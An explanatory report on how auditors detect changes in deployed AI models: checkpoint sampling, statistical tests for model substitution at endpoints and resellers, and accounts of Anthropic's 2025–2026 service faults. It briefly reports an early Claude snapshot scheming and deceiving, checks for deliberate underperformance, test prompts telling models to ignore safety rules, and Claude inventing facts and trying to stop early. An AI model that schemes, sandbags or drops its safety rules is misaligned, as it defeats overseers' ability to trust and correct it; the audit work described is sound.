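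Neighbouring checkpoints are harder to tell apart when they are closer together, because the difference between them is smaller. Suppose accuracy falls steadily from 80 to 70 percent over a training run and the auditor can ask 2,000 questions. Asking half at the first checkpoint and half at the last would almost certainly reveal the fall. Spreading them evenly over 20 checkpoints leaves 100 for each, too few to distinguish one checkpoint from the next. A straight line fitted through all 20 scores would still reveal the fall nearly nine times in ten, and the scores might also reveal a large temporary fault in the middle of the run.

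Noise can also inflate a checkpoint's score when developers choose the checkpoint because it scored highest. *SafeBranch* (2026), a study of AI agents that act in a simulator, selected each method's checkpoint by its safety score on 32 tasks and reported results on the same tasks. With one method, safety dipped at step 70 and peaked at step 90, but with so few tasks, the dip could be chance and the peak could be partly chance. If ten checkpoints all had a true success rate of 50 percent and independent errors, the highest score on 32 tasks would average about 64 percent. The auditor should therefore test the chosen checkpoint again on fresh tasks before using its score as a baseline.

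### Which snapshots do developers test?

Developers publish some information about which checkpoints, often called *snapshots*, they test. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, a safety report released with the model, Anthropic says it generally evaluates several snapshots during training. It bases its decision about catastrophic risks on the version it intends to release and on the trend leading up to it. Unless otherwise stated, the published results come from the final snapshot with its safeguards in place.

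The card reports tests related to biological weapons differently. Anthropic ran them on several snapshots and on a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, and published the highest score on each test. That is the cautious choice for a dangerous ability, since the aim is to estimate the most the model can do. For a safety behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, the lowest score would be the cautious choice, because the highest could hide a decline.

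The number of snapshots limits what a review of transcripts can find. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's description of a check for deliberate underperformance in tests of dangerous capabilities. The check used a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a helpful-only version. If the two partly trained snapshots came a third and two thirds of the way through training, a fault could last for almost a third of the run without appearing in the sample.

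The version users receive may also differ from the one testers saw. *Scope of testing*, a section of OpenAI's system card for its older model o1, lists results from a "near-final" checkpoint and from the release of 5 December. OpenAI had made incremental improvements between the two, such as better instruction following, and judged that its earlier tests for the most serious risks still applied. It may have been right, but it did not confirm this by measurement.

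Outside testers may see only an early version of a model. Apollo, an outside evaluator, tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and advised against deploying it because it schemed and deceived so often. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticizes Anthropic for not hiring Apollo again to test the final version.

Published scores are therefore an uncertain baseline. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions than those tested at launch. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, that most scores vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact checkpoint, the test software and the run. Many audits are meant to detect declines of that size. To confirm that a later score comes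 from the same weights, the auditor needs checksums of both the tested files and the files in service.

### Branches that a grid misses

Sampling checkpoints only along the main training run misses the variants made from them. Developers create helpful-only versions and other internal variants, and customers fine-tune released models on their own data. Any of these variants can develop a fault that no checkpoint from the main run has.

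Unreleased versions can still matter, because staff may give them access to the company's own systems. OpenAI now requires Astra models to pass alignment evaluations and then go through a period of restricted use before they become more widely available inside the company as coding agents. An outside auditor who can sample only released models has to rely on checks like these.

Customers' fine-tunes are far harder to track. DeepSeek-V3.1 began to go wrong after about 1,000 examples, so even a small training job can do damage. Screening customers' data for harmful content is not enough. Wang and colleagues weakened the safety of three models with examples that had passed such a filter.

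The customer may be unable to inspect the branch closely, because some providers don't share intermediate checkpoints. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not, and they urge providers to do so. Without that access, customers can test only the final model, and can't go back to an earlier checkpoint if it fails. They can still lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code at 3 percent of the default rate, they removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98 percent of the performance on the task.

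Different customers' fine-tunes do not descend from one another, so a provider should sample them at random, as it would servers, instead of using a grid. It should also test the parent model on the same questions, because a fault in the parent will probably appear in many fine-tunes. If a fine-tune fails and the parent passes, the fault arose during the customer's training, and the provider can search the intermediate checkpoints for when it began, if it has kept them.

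## How can an outsider test whether a deployed model has changed?

Customers, researchers and most regulators cannot inspect the weights behind an endpoint, so they have to judge the model by its answers. Asking the model about itself does not help much. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several open models such questions. The answers usually gave the correct family and developer, but gave the correct size or compression less than 5 percent of the time.

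Comparing answers word for word fails too. Cai and colleagues ran the same 100 prompts through two open models on their own machines and through commercial endpoints serving those models, always choosing the most probable next token. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because the hardware and serving software differed. An auditor who required exact matches would therefore accuse every provider of having changed the model.

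For each prompt, a model has some probability of giving each possible answer, and these probabilities make up its *distribution* of answers. The auditor therefore collects one set of answers from a reference and another from the endpoint, and tests whether both could have come from the same distribution. Statisticians call this a *two-sample problem*, and *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) formulates the auditing of model endpoints in this way.

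What the test can show depends on what the auditor compares the model with. With an open model, the auditor can run the published weights and compare the answers with a provider's to check whether it serves the model it names. With a closed model, the auditor usually has only earlier answers from the same endpoint. Comparing new answers with these can show that the model has changed since then, but not whether it was already faulty.

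### Repeating a benchmark

The most familiar method is to give the endpoint the same graded questions on two dates and compare the scores. The auditor needs only questions with known answers, and a drop in the score is easy to interpret. But many changes hardly affect the score. Cai and colleagues compared open models with 8-bit copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama-3-70B scored 78.17 percent and its copy 77.84 percent, while the copy of Gemma-2-9B scored very slightly higher than the original.

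Detecting Llama's drop of 0.33 points would take about 250,000 answers from each version, according to the formula for comparing two success rates. Asking both versions the same questions would reduce that number, but if 5 percent of answers flipped between right and wrong, the auditor would still need about 36,000 questions, more than the 14,042 in MMLU.

A provider's settings can also make the comparison harder to interpret. The *temperature* controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and a high temperature can lower benchmark scores. If the provider does not disclose it, the auditor cannot tell whether a low score comes from a different model or a different temperature.

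Chauvin and colleagues made a benchmark more sensitive to model changes by comparing results question by question. They asked each version of a model 100 algebra questions from MMLU, ten times per question, calculated the share of right answers to each question, and averaged the absolute differences between the two versions. If a model gets better at five questions and equally worse at five others, its total score stays the same but this average rises. However, the average does not show whether the model improved or declined.

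Benchmarks are also costly to repeat. Chauvin and colleagues report that a project called DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A set of short questions also covers only a small part of what users ask for. For example, a model could become worse at writing long programs while its algebra stayed the same.

### Comparing whole answers with the kernel test

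The test by Gao and colleagues doesn't require known correct answers, so an auditor can use it on any kind of prompt. In their main experiments, they asked each model to continue 25 short fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages. They drew an average of ten continuations per fragment, each up to 50 tokens long, at a temperature of 1.

The auditor then takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token. A function that measures similarity in this way is called a *kernel*. The test statistic compares the similarity within each set with the similarity between the sets:

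> D = (average match within set A) + (average match within set B) − 2 × (average match between A and B)

Suppose two answers from the same set match at 12 positions on average, while an answer from A and one from B match at 10. Then D is 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. If both sets came from the same model, D would be close to zero.

To find out whether 4 is more than chance would produce, the auditor can use a *permutation test*. The auditor mixes all the answers together, divides them at random into two new sets and recalculates D, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5 percent of these random divisions give a D at least as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the distributions differ.

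With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection probability of 77.4 percent against compressed models and models with a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognize its own text. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Swaps between models were easier to detect, except within the Llama family, where the test caught some swaps only about three times in four.

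Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints in the summer of 2024, through which nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models. The test flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision weights and a 16-bit version. For the two smaller models, they used coding tasks and ordinary instructions as well as the Wikipedia prompts. Each audit cost at most $1, and three audits of the cheapest endpoint cost less than 2 cents in total.

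The test flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's. Answers from Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from those produced by Meta's weights about as much as answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did. This does not prove that Perplexity had substituted another model, because its answers also varied less than the reference's, and a provider using the right weights could produce this effect by ignoring the customer's temperature setting.

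Some of the endpoints that passed may also have been altered. Together said that it used quantization, and was one of only two companies that had disclosed optimizations affecting their output, yet all its endpoints passed. Either the tested endpoints ran uncompressed weights or the test missed the difference. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

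In later experiments with the kernel test, Cai and colleagues also used 25 Wikipedia prompts and 50-token answers, but they detected 8-bit copies of smaller models less than 20 percent of the time, and usually close to the 5 percent that false alarms alone would produce. Gao and colleagues had reported good results for 8-bit copies, and the reason for the disagreement is unclear. An auditor should therefore measure the test's sensitivity on a deliberately compressed copy of the model in question before relying on a clean result.

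Substituting only part of the traffic weakens the test further. In the experiments by Cai and colleagues on larger models, the test did no better than chance when the 8-bit copy supplied only 20 percent of the answers. This happens because D falls to q² times its full value when a share q of the answers comes from the copy, so at 20 percent only 4 percent of the signal remains.

### Ranking each answer against a trusted copy

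*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* describes a method that uses more information from the reference model. The auditor runs a trusted copy of an open model, sends 100 prompts to the endpoint, once each, and draws 100 answers to each prompt from the trusted copy. Because the endpoint receives ordinary user questions, and each only once, the provider has little reason to suspect a test.

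Every answer gets a score that shows how surprising it is to the trusted copy. For each token in the answer, the auditor looks up the token's rank in the copy's own list of likely next tokens, where the most probable one has rank 1. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks. The auditor then finds where the endpoint's answer falls among the 100 reference answers:

> r = (number of reference answers with a lower score + U × number with the same score) / 100

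U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the endpoint's answer is more surprising than 73 of the reference answers and ties with none, r is 0.73.

If the endpoint serves the same model, the 100 values of r should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it serves a compressed copy that chooses unlikely tokens more often, the values will cluster towards 1. The *Cramér–von Mises test* measures how far the values are from an even spread by sorting them and adding up the squared gaps between each value and its matching point in an evenly spaced set.

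To study partial substitution, the researchers varied the share of traffic sent to the altered model from zero to 100 percent and averaged the detection probability over that range. A test that could not detect the change and had a 5 percent false alarm rate would score 0.05. The researchers gave the kernel test the same budget of 100 answers from the endpoint, ten to each of ten prompts.

| Substitute | Rank test | Kernel test |
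|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The rank test was clearly better for two of the 4-bit copies. Hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules were much easier to detect than compression, and the rank test scored between 0.86 and 0.90 on them. A test would score 0.89 if it always detected the prompt when more than about 12 percent of the traffic carried it, and below that share flagged the model only as often as its false alarm rate.

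A compressed copy that handles a small share of the traffic is especially hard to detect when its individual answers look normal. If an auditor could recognize every answer from the copy, halving its share would double the number of prompts needed. But the rank test relies on a shift in the average, which shrinks in proportion to the share, so halving the share requires roughly four times as many prompts. If the copy handles a tenth of the traffic, the auditor needs about a hundred times as many prompts as when it handles everything.

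When the researchers tried the method on live services, it flagged the Llama endpoints of two providers, Nebius and Novita, in at least 96 percent of runs. The result for Gemma on Nebius was less clear, with alarms in 31 percent of runs. On one Mistral endpoint, the kernel test raised an alarm in every run, while the rank test did so in only 19 percent. The difference came from a missing space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. Once the researchers restored the space, the kernel test's rate fell to 21 percent.

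They also compared the same weights on two kinds of graphics chip. The rank test gave false alarms in 6 to 9 percent of runs and the kernel test in 8 to 14 percent, although both were set for 5 percent. Auditors who run the reference model on different hardware from the provider's should expect some extra false alarms. The larger limitation is that the rank test requires the weights, so nobody outside the developer can use it on a closed model.

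### Tracking token probabilities

With each token, some endpoints also return the most probable candidates and their *log-probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave them. One such list can contain as much information as many sampled answers. If a token's probability falls from 40 to 38 percent, an auditor who sees only text needs thousands of answers to notice, but the log-probability shows the change directly.

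The figures still fluctuate a little when nothing has changed, because a provider processes many customers' requests together and may send them to different chips. Chauvin and colleagues therefore treat each log-probability as a random measurement and compare averages. They send the single letter "x", request one token of output, and repeat this N times for each of the two versions. If a token is missing from one of the lists, they give it the lowest value in that list. They then average each token's log-probability over the N requests and calculate:

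> S = (1/k) × Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here k is the number of different tokens seen, and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the averages for token i in the two versions. If three tokens average −0.5, −1.2 and −2.3 in the first version and −0.6, −1.2 and −2.0 in the second, S is (0.1 + 0 + 0.3)/3, or about 0.13. A permutation test repeatedly divides the 2N lists at random into two groups to see how often chance alone would give a value of S this large.

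Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark of small model changes, to compare this method with others. It creates 58 variants of a model by fine-tuning it on 1 to 512 conversations, removing some of its weights, or adding random noise to the weights. They applied it to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, which gave 290 variants, and used ten answers per prompt from each version.

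Their main measure was the *area under the ROC curve*, the probability that the test statistic is higher when comparing the original model with a changed one than when comparing the original with itself. A useless test scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

| Method | Detection score | 95% confidence interval | Cost per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token log-probabilities | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
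| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Kernel test | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The confidence intervals of the two best methods overlap, so it is unclear from the overall scores which one is more sensitive, but the difference in cost is clear. The log-probability method was also far more sensitive to some changes. It reliably detected the removal of about one in a thousand weights, while the algebra questions were reliable only when one in 16 had been removed, and the kernel test only when half had. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute and makes much smaller adjustments to the model.

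The yearly costs assume that each method's prompts are sent once an hour at GPT-4.1 prices. At that rate, a comparison that uses ten answers per prompt needs ten hours of data after a change. An auditor could instead collect all ten answers per prompt at once, for about 37 cents with the algebra questions, 16 cents with the kernel test and 0.02 cents with the log-probabilities.

In their survey of 189 commercial endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues used a much coarser rule than in the laboratory. They flagged a change only when the S between one day's measurements and the next exceeded 1 and was far above its recent average. An S of 1 means that a typical token's probability has changed by a factor of about 2.7. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning in the laboratory, but that result is a poor guide to which changes this rule would catch. Because the rule compares only adjacent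 days, it might never flag a provider that replaced its servers gradually over a month.

The 37 suspected changes affected 29 endpoints at seven providers, and 34 of them concerned open models, which customers might expect to stay the same. No suspected change appeared at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Nobody outside the providers knows what happened at these endpoints, so the survey cannot show how many alarms were false or how many real changes it missed. One alarm probably had a trivial cause, because the names of the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same.

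Most endpoints cannot be monitored this way because they do not return log-probabilities. Of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints that responded to a test request, 164 (23 percent) returned them. Providers can also withdraw this access or make it more expensive. In September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though not through its own service. That would raise the yearly cost of monitoring from $0.14 to about $1.70, which is still small.

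### Prompts on a knife edge

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, gets similar sensitivity from text alone. It uses *border inputs*, prompts for which the two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied. At a very low temperature the model nearly always picks the most likely token, so for most prompts a small change in the weights has no visible effect. On a border input, the same small change can change which token it picks.

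Suppose two tokens have equal scores and an update raises one score by 0.02. The odds of the model choosing that token over the other become e^(0.02/T), where T is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the token's share rises from 50 to 50.5 percent, which would take tens of thousands of answers to detect. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 88 percent, and a few dozen answers are enough.

The auditor finds border inputs by sending many random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that do not always produce the same token. Three draws reveal an exact tie between two tokens 75 percent of the time. The auditor then records how often each token appears and checks later whether the tie still holds. This method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest text-only method. Researchers tried it on 131 endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers, and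 found border inputs for most of them. For most of the commercial endpoints in the study, the search took fewer than 1,500 requests.

A border input is specific to one version of a model, so the auditor has to search again for each endpoint and after each change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this repeated search by sending the same fixed prompts to every endpoint. It adds up the evidence with a method related to anytime-valid tests.

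### Audits of resellers in 2026

Many customers reach models through resellers, or *relays*, which pass requests on to a model provider. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied resellers they call "shadow APIs". These offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini in regions where the official services are unavailable, and they don't document where their answers come from. The researchers found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. If a reseller serves a different model from the one requested, those papers may report results for the wrong model.

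They tested three of the services closely. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Google's official Gemini 2.5 Flash got 84 percent right, while endpoints sold under the same name got about 37 percent at all three services. Asking fewer than 20 questions of each would usually reveal a gap that wide. On safety tests, some endpoints gave less harmful answers than the official model, and others had harmfulness scores nearly twice as high.

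Zhang and colleagues also used *fingerprinting*, which compares an endpoint's answers to carefully chosen prompts with those of known models. Of 24 endpoints, 11 did not match the claimed model, and another three deviated substantially. The researchers did not treat poor accuracy or odd answers alone as evidence of a swap, because an unstable service could also cause them. They reported substitution only when the answers matched a specific other model, and even then drew no conclusion about intent. They chose the three services partly for their popularity, so the failure rate can't be generalized to the other 14.

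*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a cheaper test for relays. It uses five simple questions, such as picking a number, a letter or a colour from a list, because models have characteristic favourites. The auditor asks the official endpoint each question 1,000 times and stores the counts, then asks the relay each question 50 times for comparison.

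For each question, *Pearson's chi-squared test* compares the observed counts with those expected if both endpoints gave each answer with the same probability. Suppose that 400 of the official model's 1,000 answers are the number 7, compared with 10 of the relay's 50. With answers grouped into 7 and "anything else", the statistic is 8.0, and chance would produce a value at least this large about once in 200 tests. The method then combines the results from all five questions, giving the most weight to the strongest. If the other four questions showed nothing unusual, the combined probability would be about 2 percent, which is below the 5 percent threshold for an alarm.

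Miao and colleagues tried this on 16 models, substituting each one for every other. For the four models they examined most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5 percent of the time, averaged over the genuine model and its 15 possible substitutes. An audit of 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, plus at most 96 cents to record the official model's preferences. All the substitutes were different models, so the study does not show whether five such questions would reveal a compressed copy of the official one.

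If the relay sends only some requests to another model, the auditor can use the same counts to estimate what share it sends. In simulations with half the traffic substituted, the typical error was 6 percentage points with 50 answers per question and 3 points with 200. The estimate assumes that the auditor has also recorded the substitute's preferences and that the relay treats test questions like any others.

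The test often raised alarms when the relay served the right model with different settings, so an alarm does not prove that the relay has swapped the model. With four fairly mild instructions, such as to answer in lowercase, the test flagged DeepSeek Flash in at least 99 percent of audits. It flagged Claude Sonnet 5.5 in at most 31 percent of audits after minor changes. The test also missed a few large changes to Claude and DeepSeek entirely.

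*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* presents a test meant to separate these cases. The test flagged a small change of temperature in 8 percent of trials and a different base model in 78 percent. It was less successful with reasoning effort, flagging a switch between minimum and high effort on the same model in 61 percent of trials. That is a false alarm for an auditor trying to catch a fraudulent reseller, but an auditor checking whether users now get worse answers may need to investigate that change.

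Providers could use secure hardware to certify which software and weights they are running. When Cai and colleagues tested this on a small Llama model running on one chip with 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell by less than 3 percent, but the first token took 16 percent longer to arrive. The provider has to agree to this, and the certificate confirms only that the model is the stated one, not that its answers are good.

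### From a change to a decline

All the sensitive tests above measure how much two sets of answers differ, not whether the new ones are worse. Gao and colleagues found that, on a set of programming problems, the kernel distance explained about 39 percent of the variation in the size of the accuracy differences. In one pair of versions with a large distance, both solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems, but one wrote incorrect programs and the other wrote nonsense.

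To show a decline, the auditor needs to run a second test after the alarm. This test measures something users or regulators care about, such as medical accuracy or the refusal of dangerous requests. The auditor chooses which direction of change counts as a decline and the largest loss to tolerate, for example 2 points. The test should also use fresh answers from the changed model, because the answers that triggered the alarm are likely to exaggerate the difference.

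With a closed model, the auditor has to prepare this second test by sending the full set of questions to the endpoint at the start and storing the answers. After an alarm, the auditor asks the same questions again.

A result that is not statistically significant does not show that the model hasn't declined. If the overall score on 100 questions is unchanged but 10 percent of the answers have flipped, the true decline could still be as large as 5 points at 95 percent confidence. With 1,000 questions, the limit falls to about 1.6 points, so an auditor who tolerates a decline of up to 2 points can accept the new version.

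Such an audit detects a harmful change only if the first test flags it and the second confirms it, so the two rates multiply. If the first test flags 90 percent of harmful changes and the second confirms 80 percent of those, the audit finds 72 percent. Making the second test larger doesn't help with changes that never triggered an alarm. Chauvin and colleagues give the example of a provider that shortens answers at busy hours by making the model more likely to stop, which can leave the first token unchanged. The auditor can catch some of these cases by also running the second test at random times, without waiting for an alarm.

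## How have real declines in AI services come to light?

In the best-documented cases, users noticed the decline before the provider's tests detected it. Most of what outsiders know about the causes and dates comes from two accounts that Anthropic published about its own services. Outsiders cannot check these accounts against the company's records, but both describe failures in its testing, which it had little reason to invent.

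### Three infrastructure faults in 2025

The routing fault that sent some Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers was one of three that overlapped in August and September 2025. Anthropic gives these dates and shares:

| Fault | Began | Fixed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | From 4 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
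| Stray characters in answers | 25 August | 2 September | Not published |
| Most probable word dropped | 25 or 26 August | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | Not published |

The routing fault grew on 29 August, when Anthropic made a routine change to how it spreads requests across its machines. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code during the fault had at least one message misrouted. Frequent users send many requests, so even a small share of misrouted requests affects many people.

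The routing was also "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Some users therefore got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted each other. An auditor who sent 100 prompts in a single conversation might have tested only one server.

The fault was much rarer on other companies' platforms. On Amazon's service, it peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests, and an auditor would have needed to sample about 1,280 requests at random for a 90 percent chance of including a misrouted one. On Google's, it affected less than 0.0004 percent of requests, so the same chance would have required a sample of more than 575,000.

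Before release, Anthropic relied on benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and trials on small groups of users. It says these missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Averages also dilute a fault that affects only some answers. If misrouted answers scored 10 points lower than normal ones, the average would have fallen by 0.08 points in early August and by 1.6 points in the worst hour. Detecting a fall from 80 to 78.4 percent takes about 10,100 questions in each of the two samples compared. An engineer checking where requests went, rather than the quality of the answers, would have needed only 14 requests from that hour.

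The second fault was easier to recognize. A wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, so an English question might get an answer with a Thai word in the middle. A simple program can detect such words, and Anthropic has since added a check for them to its release process.

The third fault dates back to December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers found that their software sometimes dropped the most probable token and added a workaround. They removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, but it had been hiding a second bug, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. This bug's appearance depended on how many requests the chips processed together and even on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on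 Sonnet 4 but withdrew the change there as a precaution, so it remains unclear whether that model was affected.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first fault began. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's routing change.

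### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic's second account concerns Claude Code. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes, but did not say what share of users each one reached.

| Change | In force | What Anthropic's tests showed |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse results, much less waiting |
| Earlier reasoning repeatedly deleted | 26 March to 10 April | Nothing, in code reviews, automated tests or staff use |
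| Instruction to keep messages short | 16 to 20 April | No loss before release, then a 3% fall on one test in a broader set |

Anthropic made the second change to save money when users returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, which gives it a record of why it made earlier edits. Anthropic intended to delete the old reasoning once, when the user came back, but a bug deleted it again on every later turn. Claude continued without that record, and users saw it forget things and repeat itself.

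Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce inside Anthropic, and finding the cause took more than a week. The company now wants more of its staff to use the exact version the public gets.

The faults affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the API, which other companies' software uses to reach the models directly. An auditor who tested only the API would have correctly found no fault there, but would have missed the faults in Claude Code. An ordinary benchmark run inside Claude Code would probably have missed the deletion bug too, because the bug never appears in tasks that run from start to finish without an hour's pause, however many the auditor runs.

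### How three changes looked like one decline

These invented figures illustrate how the changes combined. Suppose that Claude Code normally succeeds in 80 percent of sessions. Lower effort and the instruction to be brief each reduce the success rate by 3 points across all sessions. The deletion bug reduces it by 15 points, but only in the 10 percent of sessions that users resume after an hour.

| Dates | Changes in force | Average success |
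|---|---|---|
| Before 4 March | None | 80% |
| 4 to 25 March | Lower effort | 77% |
| 26 March to 6 April | Lower effort, deletion bug | 75.5% |
| 7 to 9 April | Deletion bug | 78.5% |
| 10 to 15 April | None | 80% |
| 16 to 19 April | Short messages | 77% |
| From 20 April | None | 80% |

The average falls twice, recovers and then dips again, but no single user may have seen that whole pattern. A user who had manually set the effort to high and never paused for an hour would have noticed nothing until 16 April. Others would have dated the trouble to early or late March. Together, their complaints covered seven weeks almost without a break and looked like one slowly spreading problem.

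### What a daily tracker can see

Every day, MarginLab's independent tracker runs 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of programming problems, directly in Claude Code. Testing in the tool matters because the faults were there, not in the model. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the pass rate must change by about 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant on one day's 50 tasks, 4.8 points on a week's 350, and 2.3 points on four weeks' 1,400. A real decline exactly as large as one of these thresholds would cross it only about half the time.

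The instruction to be brief was in force for four days, long enough for about 200 tasks at 50 a day. If the 3 percent loss means a fall from 80 to 77 percent, the formula for comparing two success rates requires about 2,940 trials before the change and the same number after it, which is 59 days of testing on each side.

The tracker also had no score for the newest model, Opus 4.7, without the instruction, because Anthropic introduced both on the same day. Brown, in *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, puts the usual daily pass rate at about 54 percent for Opus 4.6 and 65 percent for Opus 4.7. The 11-point rise from the new model would easily have hidden a 3-point loss from the instruction.

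The lower effort setting lasted 34 days, which gave trackers a better chance of detecting it. A tracker that had run 50 tasks a day on Opus 4.6 from 9 February would have had 23 days of results before the change and 34 after it, enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop of about 5 points. Anthropic called the loss in its own tests slight, so even this tracker could easily have missed it.

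### Evidence from a user's logs

The most detailed complaint came from records of ordinary work. TechRadar reports that Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, posted an analysis of more than 6,800 Claude Code sessions and nearly 235,000 tool calls, which are actions such as reading or editing a file. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) presents an analysis with matching counts, which Claude wrote from what the user calls "my extensive data". The evidence therefore seems to come from one engineer's work on four projects, although Laurenzo said her senior colleagues had had similar experiences.

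Claude read 6.6 files for every edit it made from 30 January to 12 February, but 2.0 from 8 to 23 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6 to 34 percent, and the user interrupted it more than six times as often per tool call. These measures come from real work and cover far more activity than a daily benchmark does.

They do not isolate the cause, however. Requests to the model rose 80-fold between February and March, partly because the user had gone from running a few sessions at a time to ten or more on several new projects. New projects can call for different ratios of reading to editing. The baseline was also unstable, since the ratio fell from 21.8 in the first week to 6.3 in the next.

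The user's script for catching Claude trying to stop early or avoid responsibility fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but this is weaker evidence of a decline than it looks. The user added each phrase to the script in response to a specific incident. If the script did not exist before the trouble began, the earlier count of zero is not evidence of how Claude behaved then.

The analysis also estimated that Claude's reasoning had become 67 percent shorter by late February, before any of the three changes in Anthropic's account. Boris Cherny, who is responsible for Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News (as bcherny) and pointed to "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how long to reason and became the default with Opus 4.6 on 9 February. The analysis takes its baseline from the ten days before that date, so it compares two different systems. Claude's reasoning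 may really have become shorter without this being a fault.

### How well do the company's denials hold up?

Many users suspected that Anthropic was hiding Claude's reasoning in order to reduce it. Cherny replied that the company had changed only what users see. The logs are consistent with his answer on this point, because the estimated fall in reasoning came before Anthropic began hiding it in March.

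Users also suspected that Anthropic saved computing power at busy hours. Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team denied this, according to Techzine. The log analysis suggests that reasoning varied with demand, but its figures are mixed. After 8 March, estimated reasoning was about 18 percent shorter outside working hours than during them, the opposite of what users expected. The estimates were low for some evening hours and high for some late-night hours, but one of the highest comes from only 13 samples.

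The company's claim that it never intentionally degrades its models is harder to judge. Anthropic chose a lower default effort, knowing that results would be slightly worse, and told users so in a dialog. The model had not changed, but many customers got worse work from the product. At least one user who replied to Cherny had missed the notice and lost about a day to the poorer output.

The three changes may not explain every complaint. In another post, bcherny reported reading five transcripts from a user whose sessions were all set to high effort. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning. Five transcripts can't show how common this was, but they gave the engineers a specific fault to look for, which a falling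 average would not have done.

### A benchmark score that proved little

In April 2026 BridgeMind, which runs the programming benchmark BridgeBench, announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from second to tenth place in its test for made-up answers. Its accuracy had dropped from 83.3 to 68.3 percent in about a week. *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'* (Okoth, 2026) reports the researcher Paul Calcraft's objection that the first score came from 6 tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks in both tests, the model's score fell from 87.6 to 85.4 percent, and a single made-up answer accounted for most of the difference.

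If every task counts equally, the 24 new tasks averaged about 64 percent. The overall score therefore probably fell because the new tasks were harder. The dates do not support BridgeMind's claim either. The retest took place shortly before Okoth's article appeared on 13 April. By Anthropic's account, the effort setting had returned to high on 7 April, the deletion bug was gone by 10 April, and the instruction to be brief did not reach users until 16 April.

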